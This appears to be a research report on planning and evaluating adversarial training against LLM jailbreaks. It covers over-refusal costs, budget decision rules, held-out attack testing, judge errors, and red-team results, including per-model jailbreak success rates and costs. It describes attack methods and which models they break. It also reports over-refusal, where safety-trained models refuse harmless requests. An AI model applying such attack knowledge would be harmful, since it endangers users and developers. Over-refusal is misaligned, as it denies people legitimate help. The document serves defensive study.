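A model can resist unfamiliar attacks by recognising harmful requests in many forms, or by refusing more requests of every kind. The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't distinguish between the two. When Obidov and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on the same 30 examples, the models rejected 96% of harmful prompts, about as many as with the new defence. But they answered only 25% of harmless prompts, compared with 98% with the new defence.

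*Safety for Whom?* (2026) gives an even clearer case. It trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests and then tested the model on other kinds of harm. Unsafe responses fell from 26% to 0.1%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%, which undercuts what would otherwise be a remarkable result for such narrow training data.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers an explanation for this kind of failure. Harmful training prompts also contain harmless features, such as a polite opening or an ordinary technical word. The model can learn to link these features to refusal and then refuse innocent requests that share them. Training on role-play attacks may be particularly likely to cause this, because people use the same characters and story openings for harmless fiction. When a team adds a disguised harmful request to its training data, it can add a harmless request with the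 same disguise, so that the disguise alone no longer predicts the right response.

Over-refusal also affects how a team should measure the value of each attack family. Suppose a model has an attack success rate of 30%. Training on plain requests cuts it to 12%, training on role-play cuts it to 10%, and training on both cuts it to 9%. Role-play alone lowers the rate by 20 points, but adding it to plain requests lowers the rate by only 3 more. If adding role-play examples also raises over-refusal from 3% to 8%, the team may decide to leave them out. By starting each comparison from the data it already plans to use, the team could find this overlap before spending weeks collecting role-play prompts.

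## Dividing the training budget when forecasts are unreliable

Once a team has estimates of prevalence, harm and response to training, it can combine them into an expected loss for each training plan and compare the plans directly:

loss(*x*) = Σ *nᵢ* × *pᵢ*(*x*) × *hᵢ* + *c* × *r*(*x*)

Here *x* is the plan, *nᵢ* is the number of attempts from attack family *i* while the model is in use, *pᵢ*(*x*) is that family's ASR after training, and *hᵢ* is the average harm from a successful attempt. The last term is the loss from over-refusal, where *r*(*x*) is the number of harmless requests the model refuses and *c* is the loss from each refusal, in the same units as harm.

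A team can measure *pᵢ* and the over-refusal rate, but only by training a model on the plan or running a smaller trial. It has to forecast *nᵢ*, starting from its logs. It also has to judge *hᵢ* and *c*, and its choice of *c* can affect whether a round of training is worthwhile. In the hypothetical test at the start of this report, the trained model stopped 100 more attacks and refused 40,000 more harmless requests each day. The training is worthwhile only if the average successful attack does more harm than 400 needless refusals.

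Even the measured terms can mislead a team that takes them from another model. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested five attack families on seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Obfuscation had the highest overall success rate and worked at least sometimes on every model. But *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests and found that static obfuscation almost never worked. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapt to the model's replies. A team at a leading developer that took its ASRs from small open models would put too much of its training budget into encoding attacks.

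The choice of judge also matters, because the ranking of the seven models changed with the measure of success. The study of Claude models counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed, which should remove many false alarms.

A model's safety can also change between the trial and the release. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computing power an attacker needs to reach a 50% chance of success. For Tulu 3, an open model, the version trained to imitate example answers was the most robust, and two later stages of training made it less so. Another model's safety training raised the computing power needed much more for some harmful subjects than for others, with the largest gains in expert advice and disinformation. A team should therefore measure *pᵢ* on the version it will release, and separately for the most harmful subjects.

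### Three plans and three futures

The formula gives one loss for each plan if the team knows what attackers will do. Since it doesn't, it can calculate the loss under several possible futures. In a hypothetical example, a team is considering three plans:

- *Follow prevalence* divides the training examples in proportion to current use.
- *Even split* gives every known family the same share.
- *Reserve* splits half the budget evenly and keeps the other half for breadth and fast response, meaning varied examples that don't target one family, plus staff and computing time to train against new attacks after release.

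| Plan | Same mix of attacks | Attackers switch | New family appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow prevalence | 4 | 20 | 18 |
| Even split | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| Reserve | 10 | 11 | 7 |

The first two columns adapt the earlier example, in which attackers make 90 attempts with family A and ten with family B. Each successful attack adds one unit to the loss, and over-refusal adds one unit under either plan. Dividing the budget according to prevalence leaves an ASR of 1.2% for A and 19% for B, so the loss is 1.1 + 1.9 + 1 = 4. If all the attackers switch to B, the loss rises to 19 + 1 = 20. Splitting the budget evenly leaves an ASR of 7% for both families, so the loss is 8 whether or not attackers switch.

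In the third future, most attackers move to a family of attacks nobody had seen when the team chose its training data. The reserve plan does best there because the team can train against that family within weeks. It does worse in the other two futures because it puts less of the budget into the families people already use. The 7 is the most speculative number in the table because it assumes a fast response works.

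### Choosing by expected loss

If the team gives the three futures probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the expected loss from following prevalence is 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 18 = 10. The even split has the lowest expected loss, at 9.2, and the reserve plan has 9.6. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, following prevalence has the lowest expected loss, at 7.0, compared with 8.6 for the even split and 9.8 for the reserve plan.

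If the other two futures are equally likely, the best plan depends only on the probability that the mix stays the same. Following prevalence is best if that probability is above 67%, the even split is best between 50% and 67%, and the reserve plan is best below 50%. The experts in the earlier hypothetical panel gave answers from 5% to 60% to one question about encoding attacks. If experts disagreed as widely about this probability, a team could justify any of the three plans by choosing which expert to believe.

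Minimising expected loss is the right rule when the probabilities are reasonably good and the team will make many similar decisions, so that good and bad luck roughly cancel out. But it can mislead a team that uses the same probabilities for every plan. Suppose the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 under the even split, but following prevalence would cause some attackers to switch by leaving one family weakly defended. Moving 0.1 of probability from "same mix" to "attackers switch" adds 1.6 to the expected loss of following prevalence. If following prevalence raises the probability of switching from 0.1 to more than 0.2, the even split becomes the better plan.

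### Choosing by the worst case or by regret

A team that doesn't trust its probabilities can ignore them and use the minimax rule, which means choosing the plan whose worst loss is smallest. The worst losses are 20 for following prevalence, 14 for the even split and 11 for the reserve plan, so the team would choose the reserve plan.

The rule makes sense against an opponent who sees the defence and can bring about whichever future is worst for the defender. Persistent jailbreakers are close to that kind of opponent, but people who copy prompts aren't, and no attacker can create a new family of attacks at will.

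The minimax choice also depends heavily on which futures the team includes. Suppose the team adds a fourth future in which thieves copy the model's weights and remove its safeguards, with losses of 30 for following prevalence, 31 for the even split and 32 for the reserve plan. These are now the worst losses for each plan, so the minimax choice is now following prevalence, which has the smallest. The team would then be dividing its whole budget on the basis of a disaster that the training plan barely affects.

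Minimax regret avoids that problem by comparing each plan with the best one for the same future. A plan's regret is how much more the team loses with it than with that best plan. If attackers switch, for example, following prevalence loses 20 and the even split loses 8, so following prevalence has a regret of 12.

| Plan | Same mix | Attackers switch | New family | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
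| Follow prevalence | 0 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Even split | 4 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Reserve | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The reserve plan has the smallest maximum regret. Including the future in which the weights are stolen wouldn't change that, because the regrets there are only 0, 1 and 2.

Regret has a different weakness. Adding a plan nobody would choose can change which plan ranks best. Suppose someone proposes training almost entirely on family B, with losses of 20, 3 and 18 in the three futures. Its maximum regret of 16 makes it a poor plan, but it does so well when attackers switch that it raises the reserve plan's regret in that future from 3 to 8. The even split's maximum regret is still 7, so it now beats the reserve plan.

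Minimax and minimax regret both favour the reserve plan in the original table, which assumes a fast response. If the response is slow and the reserve plan loses 16 instead of 7 when a new family appears, both rules favour the even split.

### What better information is worth

The team could also pay to reduce its uncertainty. It should pay at most the value of perfect information, which is how much its expected loss would fall if it knew the future before choosing a plan.

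The probabilities are 0.6 that the attack mix stays the same, 0.2 that attackers switch, and 0.2 that a new family appears. A team that knew which would happen would follow prevalence in the first case, split the budget evenly in the second, and keep a reserve in the third. Its expected loss would be 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4. Without that knowledge, the lowest expected loss it can achieve is 9.2, so perfect information would reduce expected loss by 3.8. The team can therefore reject a forecasting project that costs the equivalent of five units of harm, however accurate it would be.

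Most of that value comes from knowing whether the current mix of attacks will last. A team that learned only this would follow prevalence if the mix would last and keep a reserve if not, for an expected loss of 6.0. That knowledge is worth 3.2 of the 3.8, while learning only whether a new family would appear is worth 1.4. In this example, the team should spend its forecasting money on finding out how stable attackers' habits are before it tries to predict what the next attack will look like.

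Real forecasts are imperfect, and they quickly become less useful as their accuracy falls. Suppose a study predicts whether the mix will last and is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. The team would follow prevalence if the study predicts that the mix will last, and keep a reserve if it doesn't. Its expected loss would be 7.52, about 1.7 lower than without the study. A study that is right 60% of the time would reduce the expected loss by less than 0.2.

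If the team had started with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the 60% study would not have helped it choose a plan, because following prevalence would have been best whatever the study found. Before commissioning more research, a team can therefore ask which result would change its plan. If nobody can name one, the research won't help with this decision.

The same calculation undervalues red-teaming, though. A forecaster may correctly predict a new attack family without providing any examples, while a red team that finds the family also supplies training data, which can lower the loss itself. The safety team should count that benefit separately and check that the red team's results will arrive before it has to choose the training data.

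### Planning for a range of forecasts

Distributionally robust optimisation is a compromise between minimising expected loss, which relies on one set of probabilities, and minimax, which uses none. The team starts with its best forecast and decides on a range of forecasts around it that could be true. It then judges each plan by its expected loss under the worst forecast in that range, and chooses the plan with the lowest.

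One way to set the range is to let up to a fixed amount of probability move between any two futures. Suppose the probabilities start at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and up to 0.1 can move. Following prevalence does worst when the full 0.1 moves from "same mix", where it loses 4, to "attackers switch", where it loses 20. Its expected loss then rises from 10 to 11.6. The table repeats the calculation for wider ranges.

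| Probability that can move | Follow prevalence | Even split | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| 0.1 | 11.6 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 13.2 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 0.3 | 14.8 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| All of it | 20.0 | 14.0 | 11.0 |

The first row is the ordinary expected loss, and the last is minimax. The even split is best if the forecast is off by less than 0.2, and the reserve plan is best if it could be off by more. The team can use its record on past forecasts to help judge whether the error could exceed 0.2, which is easier to discuss than whether the chance of switching is exactly 20%.

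Someone who wants a particular plan can pick a width for the range that favours it, so the team should set the range before it calculates the losses. Even a wide range doesn't help with a future that nobody has put in the table.

### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers faced a similar problem before chatbots became popular. A person can alter a photograph slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The usual defence is to train on altered images, so researchers have to choose which alterations to use.

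In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 classifiers against eight kinds of attack. They focused on two common ones, L∞ (which limits the change to any single pixel) and L2 (which limits the total change to the image). They then tested the classifiers on six other attacks, including artificial fog and snow. On their scale, a score of 100 means roughly that a model is as robust as one trained on the test attack.

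| Training | Score against L∞ | Average score on the six other attacks | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 7.3 | 14.0 | 86.7% |
| L∞, moderate | 82.6 | 42.2 | 79.8% |
| L∞, strong | 89.1 | 37.5 | 74.5% |
| L2 | 79.6 | 50.7 | 76.8% |
| L∞ and L2 together | 80.0 | 50.8 | 76.5% |

Stronger training against L∞ attacks made the classifier better at resisting them and worse at resisting everything else. A team that tested only on L∞ would have thought the model was still improving. This is the main risk of dividing the budget by how common each attack is. Pixel distortions differ enough from jailbreaks, though, that the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over.

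In the last row, joint training used whichever of the two attacks caused the larger error at each step, as a team would if it applied minimax to its training examples. This took twice as much computing power as training on L2 alone, but even the best version scored only 50.9. L2 training had already provided most of the protection against L∞, so the second attack added little. In other pairings, joint training did worse than training on one attack. Splitting the budget evenly across families can therefore waste much of it if the families overlap, and a set chosen with a method such as A-MESS may do better.

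Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later expanded the paper under the same title, with 19 attacks, and used eight of them as the main test. Defenders could not train on the test attacks. Training a standard classifier on L2 raised its accuracy under those attacks from 1.6% to 13.9% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 76.1% to 56.1%.

A method that learns which distortions to train on scored 51.1% on a set of small images, while the best single-attack model in that comparison scored 21.4%. But other single-attack models in the same paper scored 41% to 46% on those images, so much of the apparent gain may come from a weak baseline.

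Some of the better results came without adding more attacks. Mixing ordinary image alterations into L∞ training raised the score on small images from 37.3% to 45.1%. DINOv2, a large model pretrained on a huge number of images, scored highest on full-size images, at 27.7%. These results are a reason to spend part of a breadth budget on improving the training data generally instead of on more attack families.

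*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defines the problem formally. The developer trains against a set of attacks *S*, while the real attacker can use a larger set *T* that includes all of *S*. For each input, the attacker uses the available attack that causes the highest loss. The expected loss against *T* can't be lower than the loss against *S*, because the attacker can still use every attack in *S*. A test on known attacks therefore gives a best-case estimate of how a model will do against a persistent attacker who also has new ones. This doesn't hold for people who only copy a new prompt, since that prompt might work less well than the old ones.

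### Training language models for attacks nobody has seen

Researchers have recently tried to make the training of language models depend less on a list of attack families. Much of this work builds on continuous adversarial training, which changes the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model instead of changing its words. A program searches for the changes most likely to produce a harmful answer, and the model learns to refuse anyway. This takes much less compute than searching for new prompts during training.

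Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, added distributionally robust optimisation to this kind of training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the examples. Their method, WARDEN, minimises the worst average over every reweighting of the examples within a set distance *ε* of equal weights. The calculation reduces to minimising

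*λε* + (*λ* + *κ*) × log(average of exp(*loss* / (*λ* + *κ*)))

where *κ* is a fixed constant and the program adjusts *λ* during training. Each example gets a weight proportional to exp(*loss* / (*λ* + *κ*)). If two examples have losses of 1 and 3 and *λ* + *κ* is 10, the harder one gets 55% of the weight. If *λ* + *κ* is 1, it gets 88%.

WARDEN was tested on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using plain requests, jailbreaks written by people and two kinds of automated attack. The gains were largest where the original method had left the most weaknesses. On Mistral-7B, one method's average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 44% to 21%, and another's fell from 10% to under 6%. On Llama-3-8B, one version reached an ASR of 0% but scored only 65% on a set of harmless questions. Another version cut the ASR from 6.25% to 4.5% with little loss of usefulness. A team using the expected-loss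 formula might well prefer the second version, depending on the loss it assigns to each refusal.

The test used only 40 harmful requests, so small differences mean little. More fundamentally, WARDEN can only change the weights of examples already in the training data. It may help when attackers switch to a family of attacks that the team knows but has neglected. If the data contain no encoding attacks, however, it has no direct way to prepare for them.

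In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that training should minimise the average loss over all the prompts that might lead to a harmful answer, but training on a fixed set minimises it only over that set. This would explain why a model can resist an elaborate automated attack but answer the same request in another language or in the past tense. They tried to close this gap by generating prompts missing from the set.

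Hu and colleagues started with harmful answers. For each one, they used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text, to write 1,000 prompts that might plausibly come before it. They kept the 16 prompts per answer that worked best on the target model, 1,600 in total, and applied continuous adversarial training to them. These prompts were more varied than those from two common automated attacks and worked more often on other models. Hu and colleagues report substantially higher robustness than with earlier methods.

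They also prove that if the loss stays between −*M* and *M*, and the generator's prompts differ from the real distribution by an average of at most *ε*, the loss on the generated prompts is within 2*Mε* of the real one. But nobody knows the real distribution of harmful prompts, so a team can't measure *ε*, which ranges from 0 to 1. If it were 0.5, the gap could be as large as *M*. The proof also concerns prompts that occur naturally in language, which may be quite different from those attackers choose after seeing the defence. The method probably adds more breadth than more copies of a known jailbreak would, but the theorem doesn't show how much more.

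Other methods need no jailbreak examples. Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, found that removing one refusal-linked feature from a model's internal activity has roughly the effect of a worst-case attack. They used this removal to simulate jailbreaks during training. This training made three models more robust to a wide range of attacks and took considerably less computing power than existing adversarial training methods.

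*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) similarly simulates the internal activity of a jailbroken model, then learns to push that activity back toward refusal while the model is running. The defence worked consistently across six kinds of jailbreak that were not used to train it. Attacks designed against it succeeded more often, but still much less often than on the undefended model. The six kinds all fell into three groups: automated searches, long templates and prompts filled with harmful examples. The result is therefore weaker evidence about jailbreaks that use rare languages or escalate slowly over a conversation.

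If these methods work as well on larger models, a team could get much of its breadth from one general method and keep more of the reserve for responding to attacks that get through. It would still have to test each family to find any that the general method handles badly, and would need examples of those.

### What developers have published

No major developer appears to have published how it divides its training budget among attack families, or which decision rule it uses. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) announced the image research and argued for measuring performance on a wider range of unexpected attacks, but it concerned testing and is seven years old. Anthropic built its new classifier for Fable 5 in response to one reported technique, and didn't say in its account what other work it delayed to build it.

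Developers have some reason to be secretive, because a list of neglected attack families would help attackers. They could still publish the share of the budget they keep for new attacks, or the probabilities they used to plan, without naming any techniques.

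## Testing against attacks left out of training

Whichever training plan a team chooses, it needs held-out families to find out how well the model resists new attacks.

### Holding out whole families

The simplest way to build a test is to shuffle all the jailbreak prompts and hold out a tenth of them. Every family of attacks then appears in both the training data and the test, so a model can score well by recognising techniques it saw in training. A stricter test holds out a whole family. The table uses invented numbers for a team that trains on role-play, encoding and persuasion and holds out gradual escalation.

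| Test prompts | ASR before training | ASR after training |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the training data | 30% | 1% |
| New prompts from the three trained families | 30% | 4% |
| Gradual escalation | 25% | 21% |

With the shuffled split, the team would have seen only the second row and reported a large improvement. The team also needs the rates from before training, because without them it can't tell whether a rate of 21% means the training helped a lot or not at all.

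One held-out attack family may be unusually easy or hard, so a team can hold out each one in turn. With five families, it trains five trial models, each on four families, and tests each model on the family left out. It can then train the released model on all five. The trials also help the team find families that training on the others already protects against.

If the rates for five held-out attack families are 2%, 4%, 5%, 9% and 40%, the average is 12%, but the rate for a sixth family could be close to any of the five. Testing another 10,000 prompts from these families would make each of the five rates more precise but barely improve the forecast for the sixth, because the team would still have only five families to base it on.

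In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured how much changing the attack family can matter. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model with weak safety training, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests. The table gives the share of prompts that each of three safeguards blocked.

| Safeguard | Plain requests | Requests with an optimised suffix | Requests framed in ordinary sentences by a search |
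|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Detector that reads the model's internal activity | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Guard model (a safeguard classifier) | 98% | 98% | 96% |

The filter would have seemed perfect in a test that used only suffixes. The guard model looked far more dependable, cutting the search's attack success rate from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference to that rate.

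Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second attack family, in which an attacking model rewrites its own prompts. The attack success rate against the guard rose to 19%, although this attack had only a thirtieth of the first one's search budget. Because the budgets differed, the two rates don't show how the attacks compare in general. But a larger search budget can't explain the increase, and the second attack might have done better still with an equal one.

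### Checking that the held-out family is really new

Attacks from a held-out family can still end up in the training data if they are filed under another family. In the earlier hypothetical log, 280 of 1,000 attempts combined role-play with encoding. A team that filed these under role-play and then held out encoding would still train on 280 encoded prompts. The team should remove every prompt that uses the held-out technique from the training data, even if the prompt also uses other techniques.

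Shared wording between the training and held-out prompts is another leak. If one script generated the prompts for every attack family, they may all open with the same sentence or end with the same formatting instruction. The team can search for long runs of words that appear in both sets and rewrite or drop the matches. It can also reword some training prompts while keeping the technique. If the attack success rate rises sharply on the reworded versions, the model has mostly learned the wording.

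The harmful requests inside the test prompts should also be new, and they should be the same for every attack family. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the choice of request accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded. A family tested with easy requests would look dangerous because of those requests rather than its disguise.

A team shouldn't try to remove all overlap between the held-out attacks and the training data. If most new jailbreaks recombine older skills, as *Adversarial Déjà Vu* proposes, a held-out family that shares no skills with the training data would be unlike most new attacks the model will face. The team can remove text that appears in both sets and record the skills the two sets share.

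It also can't check all the data from the model's first stage of training, which may include published jailbreaks. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's paper on the design of safety tests, published on 13 November 2026, recommends new and varied test data for this reason.

### Fixing the attacker's budget

Before the test, the team should set limits on queries, messages per conversation, computing power and human testers' hours, then use the same limits to test the model before and after training. Ideally, it should report the attack success rate at several budgets, such as 1, 10 and 100 queries, because a model that resists short attacks may still fail against longer ones.

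The choice of attacking model can also affect the results. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports that one-shot persuasion, in which a model reframes the request once and gets no feedback, succeeded in 0.4% of attempts on Claude Fable 5 and 7.6% on its successor, Fable 5.1. However, the Fable 5.1 test used a newer attacking model, which could explain part of the rise.

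The institute points out that the attack success rate of one automated search fell by about half on child-safety requests, and that a stronger attacker wouldn't make a model look safer. This is a reasonable argument that Fable 5.1 itself changed, but it doesn't show how much of the rise in persuasion came from the model. Nobody has yet rerun Fable 5 with the newer attacker to find out.

The same attack can give different results each time it is run. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same search three times against the undefended Vicuna-7B and compared which requests each run succeeded on. The correlation between runs averaged only 0.62. A team that runs each search once could therefore mistake chance variation for an effect of training.

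### Adding attackers who adapt

Testing on a held-out family of fixed prompts can show how a model might handle a new prompt that people copy, but not how it would handle an attacker who adapts to the model. The team therefore also needs automated searches and human testers that adjust their attacks to the trained model's responses. The four-family study of Claude models shows how much results can differ between fixed prompts and adaptive attacks, although its PAIR tests covered only some of the harmful requests.

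| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as encoding and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not tested |
| TAP (a search through many rewordings) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

TAP succeeded about 50 times as often as the fixed disguises. But a team that trained on all but one of the fixed disguises and tested on the one left out would probably have measured an attack success rate near zero on Opus 4.8 and concluded that its training generalised.

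TAP had only three rounds of refinement here, and just over half of its successes against the two Fable models came in the first round. The study concludes that further rounds help an attacker little. That may be true for attacks that use few queries, but three rounds can't show what an attacker would find with hundreds or thousands of queries, as in the searches that Nasr and colleagues and Google DeepMind ran.

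Longer conversations matter for the same reason. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic's argument, from its November paper, that people get harmful information through gradual escalation. A model may handle the first message well and fail by the fifth. In one of the paper's examples, described by Business Standard, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals a romance scam.

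Anthropic's method has one model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says, so the conversation can go differently each time. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. This rule is sensible for measuring harm, but it makes longer conversations more likely to fail. If each reply has an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, a two-reply conversation fails about 4% of the time and a ten-reply conversation about 18% of the time. The team therefore has to use the same number of messages for both models when it compares them.

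Cisco's figures for 15 closed models support the case for testing multi-turn conversations. Attack success rates (ASRs) ranged from 2% to 65% with single messages and from 8% to 88% with several. Conley and Chang recommend breaking the results down by conversational strategy, even for models with a low overall ASR, because an average can hide one strategy that works well. A team could treat each strategy as an attack family and leave one out of training to test against.

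### Measuring over-refusal on the whole system

Some of the harmless requests in the over-refusal test should take the same form as the held-out attacks. For example, if the held-out attacks use gradual escalation, the test should include long, harmless conversations that become more specific as they go.

The team has to run this test on the whole system it plans to release. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the over-refusal rate of each of their seven safeguards separately and combined the results to estimate an overall rate of 60%. When they ran the safeguards together, the measured rate was 83%. Either rate would be too high for most products, but a 23-point gap would also matter in a system that over-refuses less.

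The Claude study shows why an attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without an over-refusal rate. Across TAP and one-shot persuasion, Opus 4.8 responded to 91% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76%, and Fable 5 to 56%. Among the TAP attempts that got a response, the ASR was 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5, so most of Fable 5's advantage against TAP came from declining to answer. Among the persuasion attempts that got a response, Fable 5 still had a lower ASR than Opus 4.8, at 0.7% compared with 3.1%.

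The study treats the TAP result as a sign that Fable 5 refuses more often without being much harder to break. But every request in the study was harmful, so refusing was the correct response. The refusals are a drawback only if Fable 5 also refuses harmless users who write in a similar way, which the study couldn't measure.

### Checking the judge

According to Business Standard, Anthropic's paper cautions that a judge may call an answer safe because it includes a warning, even though harmful content follows. The Claude study found the same pattern in a small manual check. In about a fifth of its confirmed successful attacks, the answer opened with a refusal or an educational framing and then supplied what the attacker wanted.

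*TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, has a good procedure for checking a judge. Two people with research experience, neither of them an author, each labelled 100 sampled cases for each of two kinds of judgement, using the full scoring rules and without seeing the judge's labels. For a held-out test, the team should sample every attack family separately, because a judge may miss more successes in an unfamiliar one. Suppose a trained and a held-out family both have a true ASR of 20%. If the judge misses 10% of successes in the trained family and 50% in the held-out one, the measured rates are 18% and 10%, and the model wrongly appears more resistant to the held-out family.

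Judges can also refuse to score a response. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the main judge refused to score 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly ones where the attack had worked. A second judge rated 167 of them harmful. Counting the unscored responses as safe would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards.

The number of judges who must agree that an answer is harmful can change a ranking. The Claude study used five judges, and the strictest confirmed 20% of the flagged answers while the most lenient confirmed 67%. Opus 4.8 has the highest attack success rate if one or two votes are enough, but Fable 5.1 has the highest if three or more are required. Fable 5's last place is more trustworthy because it has the lowest rate under every rule.

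### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, from July 2026, is one of the largest public tests of this kind. Its researchers collected 67 techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own. The set has 23 core strategies, 21 augmentations, 17 transformations and 6 follow-ups, which are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first reply. Even with at most one transformation per attack, these techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

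The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random. One experienced red-teamer then specified another 500, choosing which augmentations, transformations and follow-ups to add to each core strategy. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about equally.

They tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half the requests were technical questions whose answers are dangerous whatever the stated purpose. The other half were openly harmful. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used three stages for each model and domain:

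1. They tried each attack on 8 requests and kept it if it worked on at least half.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 different requests, again keeping those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75%.

The first stage discards few effective attacks, because an attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of working on at least 4 out of 8.

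| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The costs in the first two rows are the total spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks. Real attackers need only one, so the researchers also modelled a person who stops at the first success. This person tests random attacks one at a time, drops the weak ones after 8 requests, and confirms the promising ones on about 100. By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 in the four domains where the random search found any.

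The choice of method affects which domain looks weakest, as well as the total cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, gives an average cost of $24 for cyber requests on Grok 4.5, making cyber the model's weakest domain. Under the one-at-a-time method, cyber costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four domains. The models ranked in the same order under both methods, so the costs are better for comparing models than for ranking the domains within one. They also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

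FAR.AI left out dynamic attacks because each one needs its own search against the live model, which would have been too expensive across so many attacks and requests. The leaderboard therefore measures resistance to fixed combinations of known techniques. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard requires the same resistance. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably gets practical help in the five domains. FAR.AI describes this as a minimum that other developers already reach with published defences, and doesn't treat meeting it as proof of security.

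The leaderboard also isn't strictly a test on held-out attack families, because most of the techniques were public and FAR.AI can't know which ones each developer had trained on. Its researchers rewrote the public prompts because they expected developers to have blocked the originals. A good score could therefore mean that a model handles unfamiliar attacks, or only that it handles new wordings of familiar ones.

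The scores also measure whole systems, including the safeguards around the model. When the researchers sent plain harmful requests to Fable 5, Anthropic's interface rejected all of them before the model generated an answer. The zeros in the table may therefore be largely due to safeguard classifiers. To find out what its safety training had achieved, a developer would have to repeat the test in a secure environment with the classifiers switched off.

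### The judge's missed jailbreaks

FAR.AI's automated judge combined scores for whether an answer complied, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. To check the judge, five members of the red team labelled 600 answers by hand. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe answers and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks.

A miss rate that high matters when the threshold for a universal jailbreak is 75%. If the judge misses 23.6% of successes, spread evenly across attacks, an attack that works on every request will score about 76% and barely count as universal. In biology, where the judge missed a third, the same attack would score 67% and fall short. The misses probably aren't even, because the expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Still, some attacks that the table counts as failures may well have been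 universal.

The 23.6% miss rate also depends on how the researchers chose their sample. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they chose 400 answers so that about half were ones the judge had flagged. Of the answers it hadn't flagged, 28% were real jailbreaks. If that share was similar in the full search and the judge flagged fewer than half of the answers there, it missed more than 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks.

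The researchers labelled 200 random answers from the stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real jailbreaks after a second review. A sample without jailbreaks doesn't give a miss rate for the judge, but it suggests that the judge wasn't overlooking large numbers of successful attacks on models of that kind.

### What zero successes can show

If an attack has a true success rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

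*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If 1,000 attempts produce no detected successes, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.3%. If the judge misses a quarter of successes, the bound rises to about 0.4%.

In FAR.AI's random search, each attempt is one random combination of techniques, and each success is a universal jailbreak by FAR.AI's test. The result for Fable 5 is therefore consistent with up to 0.3% of such combinations being universal, or 300,000 out of 100 million. This bound applies only to random combinations of those 67 techniques. It doesn't cover techniques outside the list, attackers who learn from refusals, or the expert's 500 attacks, which weren't a random sample.

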